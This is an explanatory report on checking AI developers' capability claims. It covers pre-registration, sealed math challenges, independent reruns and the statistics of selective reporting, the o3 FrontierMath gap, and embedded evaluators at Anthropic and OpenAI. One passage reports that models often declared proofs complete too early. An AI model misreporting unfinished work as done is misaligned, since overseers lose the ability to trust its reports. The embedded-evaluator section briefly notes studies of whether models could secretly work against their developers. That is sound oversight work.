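OpenAI also kept training the model during the challenge. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more, so the five likely solutions are not the score of any single version. OpenAI published every answer, which showed how many problems it had tried but not how many attempts each answer took.

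Sealing the answers did not completely prevent leaks. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe their entry, whose solutions to two problems they were still checking. During one search, their model found a new write-up of a theorem very close to the one it needed. They suspected it came from another entrant and told the model not to use anything dated 2026. They also found that models often declared proofs complete too early, so an entrant's result depended partly on how hard people pushed for further checks.

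### First Proof in June 2026

For the second round, the organisers took over the testing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the new rules:

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers |
| Models allowed | Any, including unreleased ones | Only models open to the public by 28 May |
| Human help | Allowed | None once the run had started |
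| Time and attempts | About a week, unlimited attempts | One run of up to 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Two or three experts per answer, who weren't told which system wrote it |
| What the public sees | Whatever entrants chose to share | All answers, expert reports, logs and the entrants' code |

Four systems took part. An answer passed if the organisers, using the experts' reports, judged that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

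| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

The systems solved seven of the ten problems between them. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and added software to check and improve its work. The scores are already old, and OpenAI's later models have solved much harder problems.

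Even these rules left room for a choice that affected the scores. Errors on OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, and the organisers left that entry blank. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the problem came from a retry, and it passed. Without retries, ProofCouncil would have led six to four. With a retry for both, the score would probably have been seven to five, since the organisers think ProofCouncil could well have passed. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the same ranges, six to seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT, but attributes them to answers on the borderline of passing. A rule for technical failures, written in advance, would have treated both systems alike.

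The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls. In February, a team could have run its system again after such faults, but in June the organisers published the result with the team's explanation beside it.

The people who contributed the problems also registered their expectations. For problem 8, they gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 40% to 50% chance of a clear and correct verification, and all four systems failed. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, wrote that a correct proof unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems passed, but all followed his earlier paper on a related problem. Because Schwartz had written down his standard beforehand, readers can see that he did not raise it after the systems succeeded.

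Letting outsiders choose the problems removes the developer's bias but can introduce another. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several public models, and those models solved none of the final ten. The systems' pass rates may therefore be lower than they would be on ordinary research problems. Companies could also decline to take part. According to Howlett, only OpenAI and the three academic groups accepted the rules, so the results don't show how other companies' own entries would have done.

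### Four objections

Developers have several reasons to doubt that registration would work for them, and the answers to these doubts depend on which tool they use. A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date. A public registry, kept by outsiders, shows each plan from the day the developer files it. A sealed task set consists of tasks that outsiders keep secret until the test.

| Objection | Timestamp | Public registry | Sealed task set |
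|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration cannot be registered | Enough for a follow-up test | Enough for a follow-up test | Useful for a follow-up test |
| Models change weekly | Quick enough | Quick enough | Slow to prepare |
| The developer can run the test privately first | No help | No help | Helps if outsiders limit attempts |
| Failed tests can stay unpublished | No help | Makes missing results visible | Helps if outsiders publish the scores |

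Developers discover many abilities by playing with a new model, and they can't pre-register a test for an ability they don't expect. But a surprising success supports the claim that the system can do the task, even without registration. If the developer wants to say how often the system succeeds, it can register a second test on new tasks. This takes extra work, and *Reproducibility* notes that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers generally recommend it.

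Frequent model updates are a problem mainly for sealed tasks. A developer can write a short plan in an afternoon and name the version by a rule, such as whichever model is on sale on a given date. But the June round of First Proof took about three months to prepare and grade, and its ten problems are now public, so they can't be used as a sealed test again. A developer that releases a new version during a test should finish the test with the old one, then follow the same plan with the new one and report both scores.

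A more serious problem is that developers can run a test privately before registering it. They can test an agent overnight, see a good score and register the test in the morning as if they had not yet run it. The timestamp would be genuine, and a registry would accept the entry. This makes registration weaker in AI than in medicine, where a drug company can't secretly complete a five-year trial before registering it.

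Sealed tasks prevent this because the developer doesn't have them. They work best when outsiders also run the test, as in June, because entrants who have the problems can keep trying, as they could in February. A cheaper option is to register a pool of, say, 1,000 tasks and then draw 40 of them by public lottery. The developer could rehearse on the whole pool and roughly predict its score, but it could not pick the 40 tasks on which its agent happened to do well. It would still have to freeze the prompt and allow only one attempt per task, because otherwise it could use the rehearsals to fit the prompt to the pool.

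Developers can easily hide failed tests if their plans can stay private. Hofman and colleagues point out that two popular registration services let researchers keep a dated plan private until they choose to release it. A developer could file ten private plans for ten tests, each with a 20% chance of success. If the tests are independent, the developer has an 89% chance of at least one success, which it could publish with a genuine registration. Retrying a single task ten times would give the same chance.

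A public registry closes this gap only if it shows every plan immediately and gives each one a due date. If a developer filed ten plans and announced one success, anyone could see once the due dates passed that nine results were missing. The developer could use the registry to explain any that were missing for a good reason, such as a cancelled product. A developer could still leave tests it expected to fail unregistered, so journalists and customers would need to treat an unregistered success rate as weaker evidence than a registered one.

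## What do independent reruns catch, and what do they miss?

Even a developer with a registered plan usually runs the test itself. In a third-party rerun, people independent of the developer repeat the test with fresh attempts. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The developer gives it one attempt at each, it solves about 15, and the developer films five of those. If outsiders rerun those five tasks, they should expect the agent to solve one or two. It has about a 0.2% chance of solving all five again and a 17% chance of solving none.

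The filmed attempts all succeeded because the developer picked them for succeeding. Nobody picked the new attempts, so they can include failures even though the agent has not got worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of repeats to be closer to the average when the original results were selected for being extreme. Best-of-k scores tend to drop on a rerun for the same reason. In the earlier example of a model tested ten times on 100 questions, the best score averaged 77%, but an eleventh test would average 70%.

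Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. The agent failed about 35 of the 50 tasks. If the developer rewords the prompt and reruns only those 35, the agent will solve ten or eleven of them even if the new wording does nothing. If the developer also reran the 15 successes, the agent would fail ten or eleven of those.

### The same tasks or new ones

Tasks vary in difficulty, so the ones a developer shows are probably easier than average. The table compares three agents that each solve 30% of tasks overall.

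| Expected success rate | Every task has a 30% chance | Half the tasks 50%, half 10% | Always solves 30%, never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the developer shows | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh attempts at the same tasks | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| Fresh attempts at new tasks | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Five out of six solved tasks in the middle column come from the easier half, so the success rate there is 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10%, or about 43%. Repeating the developer's tasks therefore removes the effect of luck but not the effect of choosing those tasks. With the third agent, such a rerun would reproduce every success without testing any of the 70% of tasks the agent can't do. Someone who runs both kinds of test can see how much the choice of tasks raised the success rate.

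### How many attempts a rerun needs

Suppose the developer claims that its agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 95%.

| Rate to confirm | Attempts needed if none fail | Attempts needed if one fails |
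|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Whoever reruns the demonstration has to choose the column in advance, because extending the test from 59 attempts to 93 after a failure gives the agent a second chance. If the claim is about a kind of task, the 59 attempts should also each use a different task.

Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of succeeding on all 59 attempts, so one failure is poor evidence that a developer has exaggerated.

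Exposing a large overstatement takes far fewer attempts than exposing a small one. If a developer claims a 90% success rate and the true rate is 60%, 20 attempts are usually enough. The rerunner could reject the claim if the agent succeeds 15 times or fewer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do that badly in only 4% of reruns, while the 60% agent would do so in 95% of them. If the true rate were 85%, the rerunner would need about 250 attempts for an 80% chance of rejecting the claim.

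### Designing the rerun

The rerunner should draw the tasks at random from a pool that matches the claim, such as customers' requests for websites. Before seeing the tasks, the developer hands over its prompt and settings, which the rerunner uses unchanged. If the developer sells the system, the rerunner should buy access through an ordinary account to test what customers get.

Whoever judges the outputs shouldn't know which system produced them. Suppose graders judge 100 websites, half built by the new agent and half by last year's. An assistant removes the company names, gives each site a random number and shuffles them. The graders then record their verdicts before anyone reveals which agent built which site.

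Blinded graders may still recognise an agent's style. The rerunner can check by asking them to guess which agent built each site. The blinding worked if they are right about half the time, but if they are right 90% of the time, their expectations could still have influenced the verdicts.

Finally, whoever reruns the demonstration publishes every attempt, including crashes, because outsiders can be selective too. A critic who finds one spectacular failure in 40 attempts may show only that failure.

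Robots are harder to test blind because somebody has to put the cup back on the table after every attempt, and a hopeful tester may put it where the robot can easily reach it. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by having evaluators at seven academic institutions compare seven robot-control models blind on the same type of robot. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, ran two models without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking.

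In that design, a developer can't pick the tasks, and an evaluator can't favour a model by arranging the objects. A buyer still can't learn from a ranking how often the best robot succeeds. The experiment shows that blinded robot tests are practical, but it did not check developers' own films, so it can't be used to estimate how much those films overstate what the robots can do.

### o3 on FrontierMath

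The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In a December 2024 livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing for each answer. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested the version OpenAI had just released to the public, which scored about 10%.

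OpenAI ran the December test without Epoch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the results may have differed because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. The model had also changed.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Public o3 |
| Computing | "Aggressive" settings | Settings open to customers |
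| Software | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |

The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference in problem sets probably can't explain all of it either. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all the earlier problems, the December model would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if it had failed every new one.

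The evidence that the model and its computing changed is stronger. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* says the 25% was probably an upper bound, which OpenAI reached with a version that used more computing than the public one. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the public o3 was a different model and used less computing at every setting. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, similarly said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ.

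Selection may also have played a part, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's, but the company promoted the higher one. Outsiders don't know how many settings OpenAI had tried by then. To measure selection, Epoch would have to run the December model on the same 180 problems with the same software and computing power. If the new score were still clearly below 25%, selection would be the most likely cause.

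The gap was even larger for o3-mini, a smaller model from the same family. Marcus quotes a comparison in which OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with high reasoning and a Python tool, while Epoch's test gave 11%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, takes the o3 discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark scores closely. That is reasonable, but neither case shows that the lower score is the correct one. The December version of o3 may have scored 25% fairly even if the public version could never have done so.

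Epoch was also less independent of OpenAI than many readers assumed. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

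Epoch can use the 50 withheld solutions to check whether a model does better on problems whose answers its developer has seen. With so few problems, the check can detect only a large effect. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both groups, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points.

Outsiders can also grade a developer's runs without repeating them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes results from 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI carried out and Epoch graded. This prevents the developer from grading its own runs generously, but the graders can't tell whether the developer chose which runs to send.

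### How fast is Anthropic's research?

In 2026, Anthropic made its AI sound slightly less powerful in public than its private figures suggested. It said in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

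METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the programmer trials described earlier, read the private version and used its figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" is correct, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models are improving for any reason. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

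METR's choices also affected the estimate. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR says this lower figure could be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or to other developers tuning their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reanalyzed Anthropic's data. A reanalysis can catch a misleading summary but is less likely than a rerun to catch selection in the scores themselves. This one is also hard for anyone else to check because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

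A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic and METR, the two organisations that have seen the evidence, broadly agree on the conclusions, but everyone else has to trust their reading of it.

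### When outsiders can't repeat the test

Outsiders can't rerun a demonstration without access to the model. OpenAI's mathematics results from August and October 2026 came from internal models, and the June round of First Proof accepted only public models. A company may also change a model before releasing it, as happened with o3. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Most leading companies keep these secret.

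A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Suppose an agent scored 80% in the developer's March test and 60% in an outsider's test in May. The March score may have been selected, or the company may have switched to a cheaper version in April. Outside testers can run the same 50 reference tasks at the start and end of their own test to detect a large change during the test. To rule out a change in April, they need the March version, so developers should keep dated versions available for some months after a launch. Silent changes can also hide an overstatement, because an improved model may match a score that was too high for the original.

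Cost limits how precise a rerun can be. ProofCouncil, the winning system in the June round of First Proof, cost about $320 per problem. At that price, 59 attempts would cost about $19,000, and the 299 needed to confirm a rate of 99% would cost about $95,000. A company can pay for that from its marketing budget, but a university group often can't afford it. Exposing a large exaggeration with 20 attempts would cost about $6,400.

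Different test software, or harnesses, can produce a gap in scores even when the model is the same. Solaiman notes that a better harness could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness and 99.9% in another. Even small rules can affect scores. The instructions Epoch published for FrontierMath limit each run of a model's Python code to 30 seconds, which would penalise a model that solves problems by long calculations. If both sides run the model in both harnesses, they can see how much of the gap comes from the software.

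Independent testers may also report too low a score because they put too little effort into elicitation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for earlier models, and that it expected more elicitation effort to raise the scores. When a developer complains that a tester used its system badly, the tester can offer to retest it on new tasks with the developer's own prompt and settings. If the score stays low, bad prompting is no longer a good explanation.

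A successful rerun doesn't show how many takes the original demo video needed or whether an engineer helped. Failed reruns can't refute a claim that an agent completed a task at least once, because an agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts will probably fail 20 reruns in a row.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of these obstacles disappear if outsiders work inside the company, where they can use unreleased models and read the logs. METR tried a limited version of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

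On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better for readers than the older ones, which applied to METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,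 Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could block publication of that review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular limits |
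|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence |
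| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The details come mostly from OpenAI's and the evaluators' own statements, many of them quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

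Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about its terms. The pilot lasts six weeks and is unpaid. Transluce will publish a record of the access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce states that its access is not.

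Critics make the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

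Companies also fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals, which is reasonable because the same people may later work with a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for publication "without editorial control" and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But a source told Reuters that what companies consider trade secrets can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, and METR's report on Anthropic shows how much evidence can be withheld from readers as a result.

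### Do embedded evaluators check demonstrations?

Judging by their published scopes, embedded evaluators check safety, not public demonstrations. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed comes closest to checking a demonstration, because it tested a capability claim that the company had also made in public. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside capability tests of GPT-5, but these covered risk areas such as cyberattacks and deception. None of the agreements covers checking a launch video or counting the problems attempted to produce a list of mathematical results.

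Embedded evaluators could do this fairly easily. The company's logs can show that a film used the forty-first take, which a rerun can't. An evaluator with access to the logs could confirm one sentence per launch, such as "the company made 21 attempts at three tasks, and two succeeded". The sentence contains no customer data or details of the model's architecture, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact it under the categories named above.

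The check would be most useful for internal models, because outsiders can't rerun those. Under its current agreement, Transluce could not publish even that sentence about an internal model.
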